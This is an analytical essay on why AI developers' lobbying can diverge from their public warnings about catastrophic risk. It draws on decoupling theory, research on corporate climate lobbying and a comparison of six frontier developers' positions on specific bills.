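A company can also contradict itself without anyone in it being biased or dishonest. Its chief executive writes essays about catastrophic risk, its safety researchers test models, and its government affairs staff negotiate with legislators. If these people rarely read one another's work, the company can lobby for policies that conflict with its own views.

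Suppose a company's researchers think a bill on outside testing would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The company's lobbyists never see that estimate. Their managers judge them by how well they get on with committee staff and whether the final law is acceptable to the company. The lobbyists show the bill to the company's lawyers, who mark every clause that could lead to a lawsuit. The lobbyists then ask the bill's sponsor to remove those clauses. Nobody consults the researchers, who learn about the request from the news.

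### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between what an organisation professes and what its working units do. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who described it in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt many policies because outsiders expect them to, and that following all of them strictly would get in the way of the work. Managers therefore avoid inspecting the work too closely and assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job. A hospital, for example, may concentrate on treating patients and pay little attention to how many it cures.

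In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organisations can't meet all the demands they face, so they satisfy some with talk, some with decisions and some with action. An AI company might give worried employees an essay on human extinction and give investors a letter opposing a safety bill. Brunsson thought hypocrisy helped organisations survive conflicting demands, so he didn't use the word purely as an insult. His theory implies that a company's warnings can make it easier for the company to do little about the risk, because they satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded more.

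In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. Policy-practice decoupling occurs when an organisation doesn't carry out its policy, as when a lobbyist ignores the company's safety framework. Means-ends decoupling occurs when the organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does little for its supposed purpose, as when the lobbyist gets the framework passed into law word for word and the law hardly reduces the danger. Closer supervision of the lobbyist would fix only policy-practice decoupling.

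### How the Anthropic draft bill reached Congress

The Anthropic draft bill is the best-documented case of possible decoupling at a frontier developer. It began with the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay in June 2026. Some congressional offices wanted to see it as a bill. According to Anthony Cimino, the company put the ideas into legislative language and shared the text with a few offices already working on the subject.

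Cimino, who was in charge of Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the text in October, after Politico published it. In the passages Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino said that any federal override of state safety laws should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that Anthropic would update the draft's language on state law to match the intentions of its framework more closely. So by his account, the draft Anthropic gave Congress differed from the policy it had published. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic told lawmakers it would revise the draft.

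Amodei gave his own account in a post on X in early December, replying to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would lobby for what it said in public. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), carries a full translation of the post. Amodei wrote that he had told his team to go ahead when the requests came in because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about the framework. He conceded that the team had made a mistake in packaging the text to look like a finished bill, and another in making it override state law too broadly. He said he had not read the text himself because the company wasn't making a major effort to pass it, and he accepted that the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility.

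By his own account, Amodei spent hours a day for several weeks in 2024 rereading SB 1047, while running a company of 500 people. He talked to other developers about their objections, drafted several alternative structures, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He called the governor to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. Two years later, a text that would have overridden state safety laws went to Congress without his reading it. He gave the order and took the blame, but he didn't say who approved the final wording or whether anyone on the safety side saw it.

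He wrote that the draft was meant to be one piece of a long process and not even a first draft of a full safety law. That is also hard to reconcile with October, when a company spokesperson told the press that the draft contained policies Congress should act on. Congressional staff could reasonably have taken it as a statement of what Anthropic wanted.

The promised revision may not be a bill. Amodei wrote that he isn't sure Anthropic will draft legislative language again, and that an informal framework might work better. Members of Congress could use ideas from the framework in their own bills, and Anthropic would support those bills or propose amendments, depending on how well they fit his five principles.

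Decoupling explains the draft's treatment of state law fairly well. Anthropic had a record of opposing broad preemption, and in 2025 its lobbying matched what its chief executive said. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Within days, Amodei publicly attacked the same provision. It would be odd for the company to use its political influence to fight that provision and then deliberately give up much of what it had won.

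Amodei still defends the court procedure for blocking a model. He argues that an agency with unlimited power over releases never has to develop a rigorous process and may approve too much, whereas one that has to explain itself to a court will be more careful. That is a reasonable argument for making an agency give its reasons, which the FRONTIER Act also does, but not for making it go to court before it can stop a model.

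Anthropic seems to have taken a similar position on a bipartisan Senate bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a report by Punchbowl, says that disagreements with Anthropic delayed the bill. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. If that power resembled the one in the FRONTIER Act, the draft's limits on blocking models were company policy, and proofreading by Amodei would not have removed them.

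### OpenAI's lobbyists and its researchers

OpenAI has a large, separate government affairs operation. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that the global affairs team had grown from three people at the start of 2023 to 35. Its leader, Chris Lehane, is a political strategist who worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later ran policy at Airbnb. People with backgrounds like Lehane's know how to pass or stop a bill, but they depend on colleagues to tell them how dangerous the models are.

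Current and former researchers have publicly disagreed with AI companies' lobbying several times. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, signed its letter against SB 1047 in August 2024, two former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded with a letter complaining that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. The following month, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta were therefore lobbying against a bill that some of their own technical staff wanted. The signatories were a self-selected group from companies with many thousands of staff, so their letter doesn't show what most researchers thought.

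The sharpest criticism from a serving employee came in October 2025, over OpenAI's subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that he might be risking his whole career, but that "this doesn't seem great". His job was to keep the company true to its mission, yet he was objecting publicly after its lawyers had already acted. Perhaps nobody had consulted him beforehand, although he may also have objected internally and been overruled.

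The well-known departures are weaker evidence, because most of them weren't about lobbying. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, left that October mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish. The economist Tom Cunningham's departure in 2025 is more relevant because, according to WIRED, his parting message described a tension between doing rigorous research and serving as the company's advocacy arm. His complaint suggests that researchers and advocates were too close together and that the advocates' priorities prevailed, which is a different problem from decoupling.

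Researchers can also reach legislators without going through their company's lobbyists. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) describes how Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years on pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and posted a resignation letter on X. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. Few lobbying teams could match that, so a company whose lobbying differs greatly from its researchers' views now runs a real risk that legislators will hear from the researchers directly.

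OpenAI's public and private messages did match that September. Semafor reported that Lehane had written a blog post offering to work with Congress on national safety regulation. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices on September 9, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A government affairs department can evidently change its message quickly when company leaders want it to, so it is harder to blame the department for what it said in earlier years.

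### Google and Google DeepMind

At Google, the separation is between the parent company and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Google's submissions to governments have to serve its advertising, search and cloud computing businesses as well as its AI research. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for more autonomy, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, and that Google had turned them down.

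A parent company and its subsidiary can honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same bill. Suppose a testing law would cost the subsidiary, an AI laboratory, $200 million, and the laboratory values the reduction in risk at $500 million. The laboratory would come out $300 million ahead, so it supports the law. But if the law would also delay products built on the laboratory's models, costing the rest of the company $1 billion, the parent would lose $700 million overall and oppose it.

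The record from 2025 fits this explanation better than the record from 2026. Semafor's *The CEO of AI company Anthropic warns against deregulation* notes that DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, had recently called for internationally agreed rules on safeguards. A few months earlier, Google had asked the White House for voluntary tests and a federal override of state laws on frontier models. The two requests are compatible, but Hassabis was asking for more regulation and Google mostly for less.

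In the summer of 2026, however, Google and Hassabis published proposals a month apart for a similar kind of industry regulator. The similarity suggests that Google and DeepMind were talking to each other. Hassabis's warnings therefore have to be read alongside Google's lobbying, which still leans towards weaker rules. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic has been pushing for strong rules in the state, and Google and OpenAI oppose them.

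Hassabis could publicly disagree with a Google position. If he doesn't, legislators will assume that DeepMind shares it. But he might be silent only because he has chosen to argue inside the company, where outsiders can't see whether he wins.

### Who benefits from the separation

Leaders choose how to divide the work, so having separate teams doesn't excuse them when the company's lobbying contradicts its stated beliefs. A chief executive could read every legislative text before it leaves the company, or require a senior safety researcher to approve it. If the chief executive does neither, the company can privately ask for a weak law, and the chief executive can say he never read the text if it leaks.

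Hashim doesn't think the Anthropic draft was an accident. He writes that it reads like business interests winning out over safety concerns, and he quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. Amodei still supports the court procedure, which is evidence for their reading on the issue of blocking models, though fear of a hostile government isn't quite the same motive as greed.

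On state law, carelessness seems more likely than an attempt to preserve deniability. Deniability is most valuable when nothing is in writing, and a document shared with several congressional offices was always likely to leak. The draft also damaged the standing Anthropic had worked hard to earn with safety advocates. But carelessness is still informative, because Amodei spent weeks on SB 1047, which would have bound his company, yet didn't make time to read a bill his company wrote to bind everyone. SB 1047 was, however, close to becoming law, and the draft was not.

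Anthropic's leaders also lobby in person. Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI’s economic impact* (2025) describes Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, then head of policy, pressing lawmakers for export controls and transparency rules. Their involvement makes it less plausible that the lobbyists' positions had simply drifted from the leaders' views. Anthropic has also announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, will join as chief global affairs officer. He co-led the expert group whose 2025 report helped shape SB 53, so he should be able to tell a strong safety bill from a weak one.

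### Telling accident from design

Genuine mistakes should sometimes hurt the company. If each mistake were equally likely to favour the company or the public, five in a row would favour the company by chance only about 3% of the time. Two in a row would do so a quarter of the time, so a run that short doesn't show intent. Even a long run needn't be deliberate, because company lawyers look hardest for clauses that could harm their employer and so miss more of the mistakes that help it. Anthropic's draft had some provisions stronger than the FRONTIER Act's, and the company has conceded only one substantive error in it, which is too few to show a pattern.

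How a company responds to a mismatch is easier to observe. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that included Anthropic, asked Congress to drop three bills on chip exports. Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) reported the following week that Anthropic was leaving the group. The response was quick and public, but it required relatively little sacrifice because the bills mainly restrict other companies' sales. Correcting the draft bill would require more of Anthropic, and seven weeks after the leak Amodei was unsure whether there would be a new text.

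Internal records could show whether a company's policy position departed from its stated beliefs deliberately or because its teams work separately. If lobbyists ignored comments from safety staff, that would suggest the difference was deliberate, particularly if the chief executive had seen the comments. A lack of coordination would be the likelier explanation if no researcher ever received the text, and the company could fix that by changing who has to approve its proposals. If it left the process unchanged and the same thing happened again, the separation between teams would no longer be a credible excuse.

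Companies could also publish every legislative text and amendment they give to lawmakers. Amodei maintains that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public, so publishing these documents should do it little harm. The informal framework he is considering would reduce transparency, because a conversation about principles gives outsiders no wording to compare with his essays.

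## What corporate lobbying on climate change shows

Energy companies and carmakers have lobbied on climate change for more than thirty years, long enough for researchers to compare what these companies say in public with what they ask governments for. This research offers a method for measuring the similar gap between AI companies' stated beliefs and their policy positions, and some evidence about what narrows such gaps.

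### How InfluenceMap scores companies

InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank, keeps a database of climate lobbying by about 1,000 companies and 330 trade associations. According to its *LobbyMap Methodology*, researchers collect company websites and social media posts, statements by chief executives, financial filings, press reports and comments sent to governments, some of which they obtain through freedom of information requests. They don't yet use official lobbying registers, though they are considering it, and they can't see what companies say in private meetings.

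They turn this evidence into a grade in several steps:

1. They score each item from −2, for opposing a policy, to +2, for strongly supporting it or asking for something stricter. A company that endorses a policy but asks for conditions that would weaken it gets −1.
2. The benchmark depends on the item. If the item concerns a specific proposal from a government that is carrying out the Paris climate agreement, they compare it with that proposal. Otherwise they use the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.
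3. They combine the items into a score from 0 to 100. Recent evidence counts for more, as do positions on particular policies, comments to regulators and statements by top managers. A score above 75 means broad support for climate policy, and one below 50 means growing opposition.
4. They score trade associations in the same way and rate each company's link to an association from 1 to 10. A seat on the board strengthens the link, and publicly disagreeing with the association weakens it.
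5. They combine the company's own score with those of its associations into a grade from A+ to F.

Suppose a company endorses climate action on its website, which scores +1, and tells a regulator that it opposes limits on power plant emissions, which scores −2. The simple average is −0.5. If the comment to the regulator counts twice as much as the website, the average falls to −1. General statements of support therefore do little to offset opposition to a specific rule.

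The main weakness is in the second step, where a company can lose points for opposing a clumsy proposal because it wants a better one, so a low score doesn't prove bad faith. InfluenceMap also describes itself as neutral on policy, which is only partly true. It doesn't choose between a carbon tax and an emissions limit, but its *Responsible Climate Lobbying* (2025) urges companies to lobby for policies that meet global climate goals. Users can at least look up the evidence behind each score.

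### Climate pledges and lobbying

In November 2023, InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* compared the lobbying of 293 large companies with their climate targets. It found that 58% of them, about 170, had promised to reach net zero emissions or something similar but didn't sufficiently support the policies needed to get there. About 63 of these companies lobbied mostly against such policies. The other 107 or so had mixed records, and "greenwash" seems a harsh word for them. Excluding the 13% of companies that had no target, the 58% rises to about two-thirds.

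How much a company talked about net zero was almost unrelated to how it lobbied. InfluenceMap counted the pages on each company's website that used the term or a similar one, and the correlation between this count and the company's lobbying score was only 0.11. The type of target was a better predictor. Among companies whose targets an outside body had checked, 37% had mixed or hostile lobbying records, compared with 70% of those with other targets. We would expect this difference if outside checks make it harder for companies to make pledges they don't mean. However, only about 22 companies had passed such a check, and they may already have been more supportive of climate policy.

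A larger study from 2026, *Red Flags in Green Promises*, covers more than 4,000 companies. According to the asset manager Mirova, the study found that 18% of North American companies lobby in ways that contradict their climate pledges. The study takes its lobbying scores from InfluenceMap, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

Companies tend to support climate action in general more than they support particular policies. Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* used the same database to examine 466 companies and trade associations that attended the UN climate summits of 2023 or 2024. A third had voiced support for climate action in line with the science, but among those that lobbied most on energy, 54% opposed policies to move away from fossil fuels. BP, Chevron and Shell voiced such support and also opposed these policies.

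### ExxonMobil

ExxonMobil has one of the best-documented gaps between what a company's scientists knew about climate change and what its leaders said. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects every known temperature projection the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Of the 16 projections, 12 came from models the scientists had built or run themselves.

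Depending on the measure, 63% to 83% of the projections were consistent with the warming that followed. On average, they implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than predicting no change. On the simplest version of this score, the company's own models averaged 72%, while the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

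Exxon stressed doubt in public. An internal memo from 1988 described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

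Tillerson may never have seen that projection, but the company had circulated it widely among its managers at the time. The scientists also published some of the research in journals. Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them have given expert advice in lawsuits against fossil fuel companies. That is a reason to read their account of the company's motives carefully, but not to doubt the figures, which anyone can compare with the temperature record.

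By the time of Tillerson's remark, ExxonMobil had officially supported a carbon tax for six years. He had announced the policy in January 2009, when Congress was about to take up a cap-and-trade bill, another way to price emissions. In 2018 the company promised $1 million to a campaign for a carbon tax. In 2021 Unearthed, the investigative unit of Greenpeace UK, recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. McCoy, who thought he was speaking to a recruiter, said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans and that supporting one gave the company a "talking point". The chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the remarks and repeated that the company supported a price on carbon.

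McCoy was only one lobbyist, and he had a reason to boast because he thought the caller might help him get a job. But his explanation fits the company's behaviour. ExxonMobil endorsed a tax that Congress was unlikely to pass, while opposing rules that officials were proposing, such as the federal limits on power plant emissions in 2023. Endorsing a rule that can't pass carries almost no risk for a company, and it gives the company an answer when people ask what it would accept instead.

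### Why companies oppose, support or hedge

Some companies support climate rules that are close to passing. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), the political scientist Amanda Kennard argued that a company's position depends less on what a rule would cost it than on whether the rule would cost its competitors more. Suppose a carbon price of $20 a tonne applies to two electricity companies. One burns gas and emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so it pays $8. The other burns coal and emits a full tonne, so it pays $20. If the price of electricity rises by $15 per megawatt-hour, the gas company gains $7 and the coal company loses $5. Kennard found support for this theory in how American companies acted on climate legislation. Her argument resembles the earlier argument about raising rivals' costs, but it has been easier to test on climate because researchers can estimate each company's emissions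 before it takes sides.

Jonas Meckling added political pressure to the explanation in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015). He argued that companies decide what they want by working out whether a rule would help or hurt them, and then choose a strategy according to how likely they think regulation is:

| | Regulation seems unlikely | Regulation seems likely |
|---|---|---|
| **The company expects to lose** | It opposes the rule | It hedges |
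| **The company expects to gain** | It stays out of the debate | It supports the rule |

A company that hedges accepts that some rule is coming and tries to make it cheaper to follow, or to make sure its competitors have to follow it too. Meckling relied on case histories, which can show the theory is plausible but not how often it is right.

The history of the US Climate Action Partnership fits the theory well. BP and ConocoPhillips joined this alliance of companies and environmental groups in 2007, when a federal limit on emissions looked increasingly likely, and helped it campaign for one. They left in February 2010, after the bill had stalled in the Senate. ConocoPhillips complained that the legislation treated oil refiners and natural gas unfairly, and it may well have believed this. But a company that joined to shape a law would also have little reason to stay once the law was unlikely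 to pass.

A company that hedges becomes more supportive as a law gets closer, while one that only wants a talking point becomes less supportive. OpenAI's early record looks more like the second, since Altman asked for licensing when Congress was not close to creating it, and the company opposed SB 1047 when California was about to pass it. If Congress takes up a strong bill in 2027, each company's response to the text will reveal more than its requests in 2026.

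### Attempts to change climate lobbying

Investors have tried to close the gap through shareholder resolutions. In 2020, 53% of the votes at Chevron's annual meeting backed a request for a report on whether the company's lobbying fitted the Paris Agreement. About 64% backed a similar request at ExxonMobil the following year, against the board's advice. Neither resolution asked either company to change its position. Two years later, InfluenceMap still gave both companies a D−.

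In March 2022 a group of investors, including the Church of England Pensions Board, published a 14-indicator standard for responsible climate lobbying. Under the standard, companies should check whether their lobbying and their trade associations' lobbying match the Paris Agreement's goals, publish what they find, and act on any conflict. Climate Action 100+, an alliance of about 700 investors, uses InfluenceMap's assessments to press some of the world's largest emitters to do this.

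The results are modest. InfluenceMap's *Climate Positive Investors Are Driving Progress on Corporate Policy Engagement* (2025) reports that 69 of the alliance's 165 target companies had disclosed how they dealt with trade associations that lobbied against climate goals. Only Unilever and Enel met the highest standard. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of companies lobbying directly against those goals fell by 6%, and the number belonging to associations that did so fell by 14%. North American oil and gas companies remained the worst performers. Most of the good reports came from companies that already supported climate policy, so disclosure has worked least well on companies that oppose such policy.

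InfluenceMap gives investors some of the credit, but lobbying was also improving more widely. InfluenceMap's *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025) found that, among nearly 200 large European companies, the share whose lobbying fully matched climate goals rose from 3% to 23% in about six years, while the share lobbying against those goals fell from 34% to 13%. InfluenceMap thinks this reflects long-term investment plans. If so, companies changed their positions largely because they had invested in cleaner technology and would gain from rules that favoured it, as Kennard would predict. Without a comparison group of similar companies that investors did not pressure, nobody can say how much the pressure contributed.

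Trade associations changed more slowly. The share of European associations that fully supported climate goals rose only from 2% to 12%, perhaps because they tend to speak for the members who object most strongly. Companies with bad records still seem to keep most of their access to policymakers. *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026), an analysis by the campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out, counted 103 corporations and associations with poor InfluenceMap scores at that November's UN summit.

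Shareholder resolutions would probably be even weaker at AI companies. Founders control about half the votes or more at Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, and OpenAI isn't publicly traded. Among the main developers, only Microsoft has the dispersed ownership that let investors win at ExxonMobil.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Oil companies played down a danger that their scientists understood, whereas several AI companies publicly discuss the dangers of their own technology. ExxonMobil's old internal documents were damaging because they showed that the company was more concerned about the climate than it admitted. Documents showing that Anthropic's researchers worry about extinction would surprise few people. An AI company would be damaged by documents showing that its leaders privately think the danger is small, or that they fought a rule which their own safety staff had told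 them would help.

The lack of a benchmark is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply InfluenceMap's method to AI. Governments agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2°C, and the IPCC has reviewed more than 1,500 scenarios to see which policies and technologies could achieve that. No government has set a tolerable chance of catastrophe from AI, and experts disagree about whether compulsory tests or liability would do more to reduce it. A company can therefore oppose an AI bill on grounds a reasonable expert might share, whereas expanding coal power is much harder to defend as a way to limit warming.

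There are also too few frontier developers for the kind of correlation that InfluenceMap calculated across nearly 300 companies.

Several of InfluenceMap's techniques would still work. Researchers could give a detailed amendment more weight than a speech, and count a trade association's letter against its members unless they publicly disagreed with it. Under that rule, TechNet's opposition to SB 53 would lower Google's score.

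They could also use a bill's original text as the benchmark, as InfluenceMap does with government proposals, and score each letter by whether its requests would make the bill stricter. They wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, but this method assumes that stricter is safer, so it would penalise requests like the exception for safety updates that OpenAI sought in the EU.

Nobody appears to have built a comparable score for AI lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's grid and the independent compilation from 2025 record companies' positions on particular laws, but they don't score each document or weight trade associations by how closely a company is tied to them. Such a score would be fairer if it also compared each document with the company's own earlier requests.

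## Differences between developers as a test of the explanations

The six main developers differ in what their leaders believe, how they raise money and what they sell, but they have faced many of the same laws. Comparing their positions on those laws gives a rough test of the explanations for why companies' policy positions differ from their stated beliefs.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Which companies should resist rules most |
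|---|---|
| The warnings are insincere | Those that warn should resist as much as those that don't |
| The rule hurts rivals more than its author | Those that would pay more than their rivals, usually smaller ones or ones that don't yet do what the rule requires |
| The rule binds too few companies | Those whose closest rivals would stay free |
| It is the wrong instrument | Any company, but it should object to the same feature everywhere and name an alternative |
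| It is the wrong time | All of them at first, and fewer as models become more dangerous |
| Investors would punish the company | Those that depend most on outside money |
| The company would bear little of the loss | All six about equally |
| Those in power dislike the rule | Those with most to lose from the government |
| Self-interest has biased the estimate | Those for which the rule is expensive, and they should sincerely believe their own objections |
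| Different people hold the belief and choose the position | Large companies in which the AI laboratory is one division among many |

Comparing developers is most useful for testing the explanations about money, company structure and the sincerity of warnings, because the companies clearly differ in those respects.

### The record

SB 1047 produced the widest range of positions. Anthropic registered "support if amended" and later told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Google registered "oppose unless amended", and Meta registered "concerns". *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that OpenAI took no public position until a spokeswoman criticised the bill in mid-August, and that a Microsoft lobbyist said the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Musk endorsed the bill on August 26, 2024.

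The companies' later positions were as follows:

| Company | Stated belief in catastrophic risk | Revenue and capital (2026) | Open or closed models | SB 53 | Federal preemption | EU code of practice (2025) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong (2023 to 2026) | AI sales; public share offering in November | Closed (2026) | Endorsed it (September 2025) | Opposed it without a strong federal law (2025, June 2026); its draft bill overrode some state laws (October 2026) | Signed | No known endorsement; circulated its own bill (October 2026) |
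| OpenAI | Strong (2023), milder (early 2025), strong (2026) | AI sales; private investors | Closed at the frontier, with some open models (since 2025) | Asked for another way to comply (August 2025); says it has supported the law (September 2026) | Asked for it (March 2025); backs state laws until Congress acts (September 2026) | Signed | Endorsed its outside reviews (September 2026) |
| Google | Strong at DeepMind, rare at the parent (2025) | Advertising and cloud computing | Closed at the frontier, with smaller open models (since 2024) | No known position; its trade group TechNet opposed the bill (2025) | Asked for it (March 2025) | Signed | No known position |
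| Meta | Dismissive of extinction (2024) | Advertising | Open Llama models (2023 to 2025) | Mild praise once it had passed the legislature (September 2025) | Supported it (2025) | Refused | No known position |
| Microsoft | Mixed: its chief technology officer signed the extinction statement (2023) | Software and cloud computing | Mostly closed, with small open models (since 2023) | No known position | Lobbied for it, according to press reports (2025) | Signed | No known position |
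| xAI | Strong, from Musk (2014 to 2024) | Part of SpaceX, which sold shares in June | Closed at the frontier, with older models open (since 2024) | No known position | No known position | Signed the safety chapter only | No known position |

The EU code is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, so signing is weaker evidence than supporting a new law.

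The last column is nearly empty. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes researchers, think tanks and advocacy groups praising the act, but no frontier developers. TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" without committing its members to anything.

### Meta, which resists without warning of extinction

Meta shows how strongly a company can resist rules for ordinary business reasons. Its leaders don't claim to fear extinction, so its lobbying doesn't contradict what they have said. It also has ample resources to resist. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company. That figure covers all of Meta's lobbying, not just lobbying on AI safety.

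Comparing Meta with the other five companies gives a rough idea of how much difference a stated fear of catastrophe makes. It made little difference in 2024 to Google and OpenAI, which both opposed SB 1047 even though the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement. It seems to have mattered more in 2025, when the other five companies all signed at least the safety chapter of the EU code and Meta signed none of it.

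But Meta was also the only one of the six that released its best models openly. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, which makes rules about what happens after release harder to follow. Lovely quotes Yann LeCun objecting to SB 1047 on the grounds that AI startups would "just die" without open models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had already amended it to make clear that its shutdown requirement didn't apply to open models. Meta may therefore have refused the code because its leaders didn't believe in the danger, because it released open models, or for both reasons.

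A company can release some open models and still support safety rules. In a September 2026 post, Lehane asked for mandatory federal rules on the most capable systems and wrote that OpenAI had signed a letter supporting open models.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI are the most informative pair to compare because they were similar in 2025. Both companies sold access to closed models, needed investors' money, competed for the same customers and signed the EU code, and both chief executives had signed the extinction statement. Yet Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and fought the proposed ban on state AI laws, while OpenAI did neither.

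The developers even agreed that federal law would be better. Anthropic said so when it endorsed SB 53, but added that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". In October 2025, Amodei again said he preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws.

On August 11, 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", and that federal testers have national security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks.

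The EU half of this proposal is reasonable, since a company shouldn't have to do the same work twice. But if the requirements really were so similar, complying with SB 53 would have taken OpenAI little extra work. The federal half is much weaker. An agreement with the federal testing centre is voluntary, so a company could have satisfied a binding state law by making a promise it could break without penalty. SB 53 as passed includes a little of what OpenAI wanted, because a developer can meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent. That may be part of what OpenAI means when it now says it has supported the law.

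The need for capital, fear of rivals and lack of evidence would lead both companies to behave the same way, so they can't explain why the two differed. Any of them could still explain why neither company fully backed SB 1047.

Politics is a more plausible reason. OpenAI asked for relief from state rules when the administration also wanted fewer of them. Anthropic took the other side, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* mentioned reports that its lobbying had annoyed the White House. Deference could explain OpenAI's choice, but Anthropic had similar reasons to please the government, so we would still need to know why it was willing to displease it. Its leaders may have cared more about the safety law, or thought a reputation for independence was worth more than the administration's favour.

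The split has at least partly lasted. The two companies are still on opposite sides of the Massachusetts proposal for frequent outside assessments, although Lehane says OpenAI has supported independent audits in legislation there. Both can be true if OpenAI accepts audits in principle but objects to how often or how thoroughly the state wants them done.

### Musk's support for SB 1047

Musk supported SB 1047, a fairly strong bill that would probably have applied to his own company, xAI. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, and xAI was then building one of the world's largest computing clusters. In a post that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, Musk called supporting the bill "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", and said he had argued for AI regulation for over 20 years.

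A wish to hurt rivals doesn't explain Musk's support for the bill very well. The bill's main costs were fixed, such as writing and following safety plans, and xAI had much less revenue than Google or OpenAI to cover them. Musk did have a grudge against OpenAI, his old company, which he was suing that summer, and he may have expected the bill to trouble it more than xAI. But he had been warning about AI long before xAI existed, and in 2014 he called it humanity's "biggest existential threat".

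xAI's treatment of the EU code also fits what Musk says he believes. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the last, which deals with the most serious risks from the most capable models. A company that wanted to look cooperative while avoiding safety duties would have done the opposite.

Still, one endorsement and one chapter are not much evidence. xAI has taken no known position on SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared recent proposals from the five developers they considered most vocal about regulation, and xAI was not among them. The AI Safety Index also found that xAI's rhetoric about safety went further than its behaviour. So Musk may sincerely want a law while doing less for safety than he could without one, as the two-company game predicts.

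The case also suggests that a company's position depends partly on who decides it. Musk controls xAI and could endorse a bill in a post without first persuading a parent company or a lobbying department.

### Google, Microsoft and the effect of company structure

Google and OpenAI took nearly the same positions. Both opposed SB 1047, asked for preemption in March 2025 and signed the EU code that summer. If the separation between Google and DeepMind were the main cause of Google's resistance, Google should have resisted more than OpenAI, where the chief executive who gave the warnings also ran the whole company. The separation may well explain Google's lobbying, but a company can evidently contradict its warnings without such a separation.

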